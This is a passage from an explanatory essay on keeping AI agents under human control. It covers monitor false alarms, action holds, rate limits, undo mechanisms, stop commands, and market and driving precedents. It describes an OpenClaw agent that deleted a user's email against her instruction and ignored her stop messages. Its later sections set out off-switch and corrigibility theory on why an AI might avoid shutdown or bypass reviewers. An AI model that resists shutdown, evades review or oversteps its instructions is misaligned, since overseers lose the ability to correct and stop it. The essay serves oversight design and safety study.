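An agent can report doubt about its instructions much earlier. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent reports several kinds of uncertainty with each action, so that it can ask for clarification when a task leaves something out. If the owner said "pay the plumber" and two plumbers have sent invoices, the agent can ask which one to pay before it does anything.

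Confidence scores can also fail to single out dangerous actions, even when they match the agent's overall success rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the score is always the same, so any threshold makes the agent ask about either every action or none. An agent that is confident but wrong won't ask at all. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating how critical each decision is and calling in a person for the critical ones. For a payments agent, that could mean asking about every transfer above €10,000, however confident the agent is.

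### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at 2 minutes each takes about 34 hours.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

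> share of alarms that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Raising detection from 90 to 100 percent adds one true alarm a day but doesn't reduce the number of false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes the same point about screening travellers, where even extremely accurate systems produce many false alarms because so few travellers are dangerous.

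A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a percentage of actions or of runs. If the 100,000 actions come from 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of actions will interrupt about 63 percent of harmless runs, assuming its errors are independent. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues built wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of whole runs, which would be about 24 false alarms a day here.

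The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on what an alarm triggers. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites a system that restarts unpromising runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. It still reduces text processing by 14.6 to 20.4 percent, because a false alarm only leads to a restart. If a company sent 5 percent of its 99,990 harmless daily actions to human reviewers, they would spend 167 hours a day checking about 5,000 false alarms.

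A company could end up with that workload by asking for earlier warnings. Suppose the monitor with the 1 percent rate gives 20 minutes of warning, and the company wants an hour. If relying on weaker, earlier signs raises the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, experts will have to do 133 more hours of review every day.

If the company doesn't hire enough reviewers, false alarms also use up the warning time. At the 1 percent rate, about 42 alarms arrive every hour, and one reviewer can handle 30. The queue grows by 12 an hour, so in less than an hour a new alarm waits 20 minutes before anyone opens it, and by then the warning time has run out, even though the monitor raised the alarm in time.

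*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models every alarm as drawing on the same limited supply of human attention, and argues that adding alarms can therefore make a system less safe. The paper also found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, so some alarms that one reviewer dismisses as false would worry another.

The company can reduce reviewers' workload without a better monitor by checking only the actions that could cause the harm in question. Most of what an agent does, such as reading files or drafting messages, may be unable to cause it. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions can move money, and all 10 harmful ones are among them, the same monitor raises about 20 false alarms and 9 true ones, which take just under an hour a day to review.

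## Holding actions back and making them reversible

A company that can't get an earlier warning can instead delay the point at which its actions become irreversible. This works even for actions that nobody could have predicted. The company can hold each action before carrying it out, try the system on a few cases first, limit how fast it acts, or arrange a way to undo the results.

### Holding every action for a fixed time

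A hold of *h* minutes adds *h* minutes to the warning time, as long as reviewers can see the action when the hold begins and the system can't change it afterwards. The hold also delays every good action by *h* minutes. If a company makes 50 payments an hour and holds each for 40 minutes, about 33 are waiting at any moment. That queue is useful when a reviewer discovers a fraud, because other payments to the same account may still be in it.

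The bank or the payment software should enforce the hold, because an instruction to wait works only if the agent follows it. The software should also check each payment again when the hold ends, in case the supplier has cancelled the order since a reviewer looked at the invoice.

Holds work when the harm begins at release, as it does with most payments, emails and deletions, but not when waiting is itself harmful. A factory robot can wait before it starts to move, but once its arm is swinging towards somebody, it is too late for a hold. A hold on outgoing email also doesn't protect a password that the agent has already typed into a website, so the company has to control what the agent can read as well.

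### Starting with a few cases

In a staged release, a company tries a new system on a small share of cases and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. If a new version of the payments agent mishandles 1 percent of invoices, a trial on 100 invoices has a 63 percent chance of including at least one mishandled invoice, and a trial on 300 has a 95 percent chance. Someone also has to notice the error before the trial ends. If suppliers complain about missing payments only after 30 days, a three-day trial will probably show no problems.

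A staged release limits how many people a fault can hurt, but it slows the rollout and requires running two versions at once. The people in the trial still bear the risk, so it is a poor safeguard against harms that are unacceptable even once, such as a serious injury or a leaked customer database. An attacker who knows about the trial can also wait until it is over to attack.

### Limiting the rate

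A rate limit caps the damage a system can do while people are still responding:

> greatest loss before a veto takes effect = rate limit × response time

With a limit of €2,000 a minute and the 33-minute response time from the payments example, the company could lose €66,000. To keep the loss below €10,000, it would have to lower the limit to about €300 a minute. That still allows €144,000 over an eight-hour day. But one €8,000 invoice would use up almost half an hour of the allowance, and the company would struggle on the day it pays salaries.

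The formula only holds if somebody notices the problem. If nobody does, a thief who stays under the limit can take €300 a minute all weekend, which comes to €864,000. Rate limits also don't prevent a single disastrous action, such as sending a confidential file.

### Undoing and compensating

Software can often restore a deleted file exactly, but it can usually only compensate for effects outside the company's own computers. Database engineers have had a method for this since 1987, called a saga, which pairs each step of a long job with a step that compensates for it. If an agent reserves stock, books a van and pays the supplier, the compensating steps run in reverse order, so the agent asks for a refund, cancels the van and then releases the stock. Any of these steps can fail. The supplier may refuse the refund, or the van company may keep the deposit.

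A company that relies on compensation has to include the time compensation takes in its response time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorization for the last kind. It also points out that compensation gets harder when several agents work at once. By the time one agent tries to release the stock, another may have promised it to a customer.

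An agent may not be able to tell whether there is anything to undo. In one example from *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures recovery separately from skill at the task, a payment service charges the customer but its reply to the agent is lost. The agent sees only that the connection timed out. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice. The usual precaution is to number each request so that the service can recognize a repeat.

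### Recent designs for AI agents

Most work on agents includes no way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a way to do so in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

The more developed designs both hold actions back and make them reversible. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent work on copies of files and holds its outgoing messages and requests in a queue until the software has checked the task as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a computer failure reads a log that contains a secret key, writes a summary and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, and only someone who sees them together would notice that the message may contain the key.

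In each of the 45 workflows the researchers tested, the agent caused a forbidden effect when it had no protection. Imitations of existing defences, which mostly check one step or one message at a time, prevented 14 of these effects, missed 26 and detected 5 too late. *Cordon* caught all 45 beforehand, but the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk their design addresses, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. On two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with the system as without it.

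In a test where the software approved every permission request, tasks took 31.35 seconds on average, compared with 25.55 seconds without protection. The extra 5.8 seconds do not show how long a human reviewer would need to judge the same requests.

In tests where an agent had made a mistake, *Cordon* typically restored the files in about 4 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. Two common commands in Git, a tool programmers use to keep old versions of their work, typically left 73 differences behind, and work could not resume in any trial. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports a related gap in a simple undo log, which records the agent's own edits but misses changes made by programs the agent runs. Chen and colleagues don't claim that *Cordon* can undo a message once it has been sent, and its protection covers only actions that pass through their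 software.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. Among the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss. The paper's system, YoloFS, keeps every change in a separate area until the user accepts it, and the agent can't accept its own changes. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the agents mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject the changes.

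YoloFS lets the user review most file changes together at the end instead of approving them in advance. Reading a password can't be undone, so the system blocks access to sensitive files and asks the user first. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

Ideally, a reviewer would see how an action could be undone before allowing it. Two earlier systems, SagaLLM and STRATUS, can reverse an agent's steps after a failure, but *POLAR* (2026) criticizes them because people can audit the reversal only after it has happened.

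### What happens when nobody answers

Every hold ends, so the designer has to choose what the system does if the expert hasn't responded by then. The system can proceed, wait, or fall back to a smaller set of actions.

| Default on silence | When it suits | On a busy day | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Delay costs more than the occasional mistake, or people can easily undo the action | Actions go ahead unread | Act at night, or bury the reviewer in alerts |
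| Wait | The system can wait in a safe state | Good actions pile up and reviewers approve them in bulk | Trigger reviews on purpose to bring work to a halt |
| Fall back | Stopping everything would do harm, but some actions are known to be low-risk | The reduced service becomes the normal one | Force the fallback, then exploit whatever it still allows |

For a single payment, the choice between proceeding and waiting depends on expected cost. Let *q* be the chance that the payment is bad, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *D* the cost of delaying a good one. Proceeding is cheaper if:

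> *qL* < (1 − *q*)*D*

If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a €1,400 payment has an expected loss of €1.40. Delaying it might bring a €40 late fee, so the company should let it proceed. A €500,000 payment has an expected loss of €500, so the company should wait.

The company needs *q* to be the chance that a payment is bad *given that nobody answered*, because attackers choose moments when nobody will answer. If 5 percent of unanswered payments are bad, the expected loss on the €1,400 payment rises to €70, compared with €38 for delay, and waiting becomes the better default. Once a company lets payments proceed when nobody answers, its past fraud rate may therefore no longer be a good guide.

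The fallback mode needs just as much care. An agent might keep paying electricity bills and known suppliers up to €500 while larger payments wait. This keeps basic operations running, but an attacker who can change a known supplier's bank details could exploit it to receive payments. The fallback should therefore refuse to pay suppliers whose bank details changed recently.

### Time locks on blockchains

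Some blockchain services let people who own their tokens vote on changes to the software. A time lock then delays each approved change, often for two days. Anyone can read the change during the delay, and it takes effect unless someone cancels it.

In July 2024 a group of token holders narrowly won a vote at Compound, a lending service, to move tokens worth about $24 million into a vault the group had set up. Before the transfer happened, the group's leader negotiated with others at the service and agreed to cancel it. The delay between the vote and the transfer gave objectors time to bargain for the cancellation, though it did not by itself give them a veto.

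Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, put its waiting period before the decisive vote, which left observers no time to respond once a proposal had enough votes to pass. In April 2022 an attacker published a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's funds. An emergency procedure required a one-day wait and a two-thirds majority. The proposal was public for that day but had too little support to pass. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain the votes, and carried out the proposal, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost roughly $180 million.

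Time locks delay repairs as well as attacks. When a faulty update in 2021 made Compound pay out too many tokens, the correction had to go through the usual process, which takes about a week.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The best-documented holds are in financial markets. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A fund manager's program had been selling E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., as buyers left the market.

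At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the futures trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The original program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which advised the two American market regulators, concluded that the pause had worked because it gave other traders' computers a chance to enter buy orders. CME Group pointed out that share prices kept falling steeply after futures prices had stopped falling, and that share trading had no such pause. CME owned the safeguard and so had an interest in saying this, and one afternoon is not a controlled experiment, but the timing is hard to dismiss.

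Nobody had to make a judgement in those five seconds. The exchange had decided beforehand what would trigger the pause and how long it would last, and its own software carried it out. Understanding, deciding and transmitting therefore took almost no time. A mistaken pause would also have done little harm, so the exchange could stop trading without knowing why prices were falling.

The five-second pause was long enough for computers but too short for people. Many trading firms' programs had shut down that afternoon until senior staff could review and restart them, which takes far longer. The committee doubted that five seconds would be enough if prices were falling because of real news, and recommended considering a second, longer pause for cases where the first attracted no buyers.

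FOW reports that after trading closed, the stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from earlier ones. They let many other bad trades stand. In the committee's view, uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled had itself done damage, because it made traders more likely to withdraw from the market. If a company plans to reverse some of its agent's actions, it should announce in advance which ones.

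### Price bands

In June 2010 regulators and exchanges began testing trading pauses for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for at least five minutes. They introduced the rule in stages, starting with the S&P 500 companies and extending it in September. The committee found two weaknesses. A single mistaken trade could set off a pause, and trading stayed closed for the full five minutes even if buyers came back after ten seconds.

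The rule that followed prevents the bad trade from happening. Software calculates a price band around the average price of the past five minutes, and nobody can trade outside it. For a large company's share at $25, the band usually runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it. If they do neither, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

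If nobody responds, the default is therefore to wait, but only after a 15-second period in which the problem can resolve itself, as it usually does. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 of these periods in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, about one for every nine periods. An AI company could copy this by giving automatic checks a few seconds to clear a suspicious action before a person has to look at it.

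### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a fault in a trading program cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the regulator, the SEC, describes several of the safeguards in this section failing at once. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

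Knight had released the new software to a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The software was for a trading scheme that didn't begin until 1 August, so the staged release could hardly have revealed the mistake before then. When the scheme began, the eighth server ran old code that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled, and it made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

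From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old code. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed the strange positions when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits they were supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The program built up positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so it would have reached an automatic $2 million limit in about a second.

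Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. They tried to undo the change by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, but this made things worse because those servers then ran the old code too. Halting the program, unlike repairing it, did not require them to understand the fault.

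A pause set in advance needs a trigger that software can measure, such as Knight's $2 million limit. A fraudulent invoice may not provide one. Knight already had automatic shutdowns that stopped some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit, but the program that sent the firm's orders to the market had none.

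## Stopping a system that is already acting

Stopping a system requires less understanding than vetoing its decisions, as the Knight Capital case showed, but it can interrupt jobs that are more dangerous half finished than finished. Machine builders have long had rules for this problem.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The first two columns below follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, which covers the European edition. The third column is an analogy with software and is not in the standard.

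| Category | What happens | Equivalent for a payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Kill the program in the middle of a step |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest, then the power goes off | Finish or cancel the current payment, record it, then close the program |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest and the power stays on | Finish or cancel the current payment, then wait with the program open |

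Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine, but it can be the most dangerous. A crane that holds steel with an electromagnet drops it when the current fails. In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, while in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. Machines can also keep moving without power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a stop. If a heavy blade takes 60 seconds to coast to a stop but its motor can brake it in 5, cutting the power leaves it spinning for 55 seconds longer.

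A controlled stop relies on controls that may themselves be faulty. A designer can therefore start a controlled stop and then cut the power after a fixed time, whether or not the machine has come to rest.

According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, which quotes the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. It must also override all other functions in every mode. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the power on.

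Software can also fail badly when someone stops it abruptly. Suppose an operator kills a payments agent after it has sent 60 of 100 payments but before it has recorded which ones. If the company restarts the batch, it may pay 60 suppliers twice, but if it doesn't, 40 go unpaid. A controlled stop avoids this, but the company has to decide whether the agent should finish the payment in progress, which may be the fraudulent one the operator was trying to prevent.

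For less urgent problems, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* recommends temporary interventions. The system resumes by itself after a set time or event, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. For example, a driver who sees a group of small children can pause a self-parking car until they have passed. This is convenient for parking, but if a reviewer pauses a suspicious payment for an hour and is then called into a meeting, the payment will go out unreviewed when the hour ends.

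### A safe state on the motorway

A machine can wait for a person only if it has a safe state to wait in. A car at 130 km/h has none until it stops, and stopping takes time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what must happen when a car with automated lane keeping needs its driver, who may be watching a film, to take over. These systems steer, brake and accelerate on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

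1. The car issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It uses a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and turns off the film if it is playing on the car's own display.
2. The car keeps driving. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning, which from then on has to include vibration unless the car is standing still.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
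4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. If the car waits the full 10 seconds at a constant speed and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs the following distances:

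| Speed | Distance while waiting | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

Secondary sources disagree about these times. *Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the regulation's minimum transition time as 4 seconds and uses that as a default in its own design. In the regulation, 4 seconds is only the deadline for escalating the warning, and 10 seconds is the earliest time for the manoeuvre. With the invented lognormal response times from the driving example, about 22 percent of drivers need more than 4 seconds, but only 1 percent need more than 10.

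The driver does not always get ten seconds to take over. If a load falls off a truck ahead, the car can issue its takeover demand only when it detects the obstacle, and it has to avoid a crash by itself if the driver is too slow. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

The car also has to check that a driver is available before it needs one. It looks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it can't confirm at least two of these within 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it makes a transition demand. Similarly, a company's payment software could block large transfers whenever no reviewer has logged in recently.

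A car stopped in a motorway lane is hardly safe, and the regulation requires only that risk be reduced as much as circumstances allow. Manufacturers may let the system drive faster than 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. Holding all payments is a similar compromise for a company, because an hour's delay is harmless on most days but not on the day salaries are due.

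The regulation doesn't always give the driver's command priority. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching the system off until the danger of a collision has passed. It may also weaken or ignore steering that would cause an imminent crash. An emergency stop on a factory machine has to override everything else because it brings the machine to rest. But switching off lane keeping leaves a moving car that someone still has to drive, so doing so at the wrong moment could cause a crash.

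### What a stop has to reach

A person who presses a machine's emergency stop can see whether the machine has stopped. This is harder to tell with an AI agent, because it may have started work in several places, and closing its chat window would then end only part of that work.

| What may keep going | Why a stop can miss it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents, to which the agent has given parts of the job | The command reaches only the agent in charge | Cancel every descendant and check what is left |
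| Background programs | They run separately from the agent that started them | End each program |
| Scheduled jobs | The schedule survives on disk and starts the agent again | Disable the schedule |
| Remote sessions | The work is running on another computer | End the session on that computer |
| Copied credentials | A copied password or access key works from anywhere | Have the service that issued them revoke them |
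| Requests already sent | The bank or mail server now has them | Ask the recipient to cancel, if it still can |

OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps. Whether stopping it also stops its sub-agents depends on the exact command. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, "/stop" ends the agent's current work, clears the queue and cancels all active sub-agents below it. Another abort command doesn't reach the sub-agents unless the caller names a particular run. Sub-agents also carry on when the agent that started them finishes or times out. By default, each agent can have five active sub-agents, down to a depth of five levels. In principle that allows thousands of descendants, although only eight run at once.

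Turning the program off may not end the work either. When OpenClaw's central process restarts, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically, even if someone had killed the process by force. This is useful after a power cut, but it also restarts sub-agents that someone killed the process to stop. OpenClaw does stop reviving a sub-agent that it has had to revive repeatedly within a short time. Cloudflare's *Sub agents* describes another platform where a sub-agent stopped by force starts again the next time a program calls it, with its stored data intact.

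Background programs need a separate command. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to end them. This works when the agent is behaving normally, but an emergency procedure shouldn't depend on the system it is meant to stop.

A company can avoid most of these gaps by controlling what the agent needs to do harm. If the bank refuses all instructions from the agent's account, any sub-agents still running can't use it to make payments. The company can then close the programs in an orderly way, disable the schedules and look for leftover sessions. Blocking the account first may leave a payment half finished, as a category 0 stop can, so the software needs a record of each step.

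A stop command should also report what it failed to stop. OpenClaw's "/stop" reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it couldn't, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. According to its documentation, an acknowledged request doesn't mean everything has finished shutting down, so the halting time may continue after the screen says "stopped".

### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

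On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had been deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She said she had rushed to the computer it was running on as if she were defusing a bomb.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes her screenshots. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room, and this lost her instruction. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail.

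These messages probably failed because OpenClaw did not recognise them as commands to stop. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the earlier version recognised "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The message had to consist of that word alone. None of Yue's three commands qualified, so if she was running that version, the program would have treated them as ordinary conversation. PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply to Yue saying that a plain "stop" would have worked.

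The release notes for OpenClaw's test version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new stop phrases. The current documentation lists twenty in English and more in other languages. But matching is still strict, so "please stop deleting my email" doesn't count as a stop phrase. By default, a message that doesn't match goes to the AI model as guidance at the next break in its work. A person in a panic shouldn't have to remember the right wording, and with a large red button they wouldn't need to.

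The evidence comes almost entirely from Yue. PC Gamer raised the possibility that the story wasn't real, and nobody has published an independent log. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Yue wrote that she watched it delete her inbox. It is also unclear which version of OpenClaw she was running. But her account fits the screenshots and the code, so the failure of the stop messages is more certain than the amount of email lost.

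*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" because she had tried the agent only on a small test inbox. That trial could not reveal a fault that appears only in a large inbox. Her instruction to ask first also existed only in the conversation. If the email software had required her approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, even after losing the instruction.

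### The off-switch game

Nothing in Yue's account suggests that the agent was trying to stay on, but a more capable system might have a reason to. If it chooses whatever best achieves its goal, and it can't achieve that goal while switched off, it does better by avoiding shutdown.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch enabled. In the paper's model, the machine aims to benefit a human but is unsure whether a planned action would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

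As an invented example, suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10, and assigns a value of 0 to being off.

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

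Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because the human filters out the bad cases. The machine therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, even though nobody programmed it to value obedience.

Now suppose the judge is wrong at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*:

> value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

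Deferring is worth more than 2 only if *e*, the chance that the judge is wrong, is below 0.4. If the judge is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, and the machine does better by ignoring the switch.

The machine's confidence matters just as much. If it assigns a probability *p* of at least one half to the action being good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only if the judge's error rate *e* is less than 1 − *p*. A machine that is 95 percent sure should defer only to a judge who errs less than 5 percent of the time. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a very good judge. A confident machine has the weakest incentive to defer even when it is wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

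The model also has no clock, since the machine waits for as long as the human needs. A simple extension adds one. Suppose a perfect judge reaches only a share *q* of cases in time and the rest proceed:

> value of deferring = 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*

Deferring is worth 6 if the judge reviews every case in time, 4 if the judge reviews half of them, and 2 if the judge reviews none, which is the same as having no switch. Slow review reduces the benefit of the switch, but under these assumptions it doesn't give the machine a reason to disable the switch.

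But if unanswered cases never go ahead, deferring is worth just 6*q*, which beats acting only if *q* is more than one third. A company that has too few reviewers and makes every unanswered action wait may therefore give such a machine a reason to bypass the reviewers.

Reviewers who hurry answer more cases but make more mistakes. If unanswered cases proceed, the value is 2 + *q*(4 − 10*e*), where *q* is the share of cases answered and *e* is the error rate among them. Fast reviewers who answer 90 percent of cases and err in 30 percent of those give a value of 2.9. Careful reviewers who answer 60 percent and err in 10 percent give 3.8. The careful reviewers do better in this example, though a larger loss from bad actions could change the result.

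### What the human can see

The strongest assumption in the off-switch game is that the human knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. They found that a machine that shares the human's goals may do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational.

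Suppose a supplier really has changed banks and the agent has seen the proof. The reviewer sees only a new account number and sensibly vetoes the payment, so the agent expects +10 from paying and 0 from asking. The agent could show the reviewer the proof, which is one more reason to attach evidence to each request. But Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human and machine a limited channel of communication can make the machine defer less often, although it never lowers the result they can achieve together.

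Ryan Carey raised another objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). The incentive to defer depends on the machine being uncertain in the right way about what people want. The off switch is supposed to let people correct programmers' mistakes, but a mistake in setting up the machine's beliefs may lead it to conclude that it has nothing to learn from the human and ignore the switch.

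### Learning from being interrupted

Systems that learn by trial and error may also learn to avoid behaviour that leads to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying earns a larger reward because it is more important, but when it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it inside.

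Suppose a robot earns 10 a day for carrying outdoors and 6 for sorting indoors, but people interrupt it on half of its outdoor days before it has earned anything. If the robot averages its actual results, it values going outside at 5 and learns to stay in, which nobody wanted. In another setting, a robot could learn to hide from the person who can switch it off.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, is safely interruptible because it values an action by the best available next step, even if someone forces the agent to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, is not safely interruptible because it learns from the step the agent actually took, but a small change fixes this.

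Their proof requires the agent to go uninterrupted often enough to keep learning. That is acceptable if the robot might get wet, but not if it might run somebody over. The proof also concerns what an agent learns from repeated interruptions, so it gives less assurance about a system that can predict that a permanent shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal.

Groups of agents can also lose the protection, because when people interrupt one agent, the others see its changed behaviour and may adapt to it. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues propose that agents should not learn from experiences affected by interruptions. This requires the agents to know when an interruption has taken place.

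### Corrigibility

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set a broader goal in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though its goals might give it reasons to resist. For a system with a shutdown button, they wanted an objective that would:

- make the system shut down when someone presses the button
- give it no reason to prevent a press
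- give it no reason to cause a press
- make any new system it builds obey the button too
- otherwise leave it to do its normal job.

A method called utility indifference compensates the system for being shut down. Suppose finishing its job is worth 10 points to the system, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The system's expected score is 7, and disabling the button would raise it to 10, so the system would give up as much as 3 points to disable it. If the designers add 10 points whenever somebody presses the button, the system gets 10 either way and has no reason to interfere.

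If a system is compensated for exactly what it loses when someone presses its stop button, it has no reason to repair a broken button or to give one to the sub-agents it creates. If the designers set the compensation too high by mistake, the system gains by provoking a press, perhaps by frightening its operators. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

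In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proved that agents whose preferences satisfy some ordinary-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Designers who want to avoid this would have to drop at least one of those conditions. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they are shut down at different times.

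### Obedience needs a vigilant human

The main concept in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* (2023), shutdown instructability, sets conditions for both the system and the human. The system must shut down when the human asks (obedience), and the human must ask whenever continuing would be worse (vigilance). If shutting down is itself harmless, meeting both conditions protects the human from harm on average.

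They compare this with shutdown alignment, under which the system shuts down in the right cases whether or not anyone has asked. A payments agent that stops itself after detecting fraud could meet this weaker standard while its reviewer is asleep. But shutdown alignment leaves people dependent on the system's judgement, whereas shutdown instructability preserves their own.

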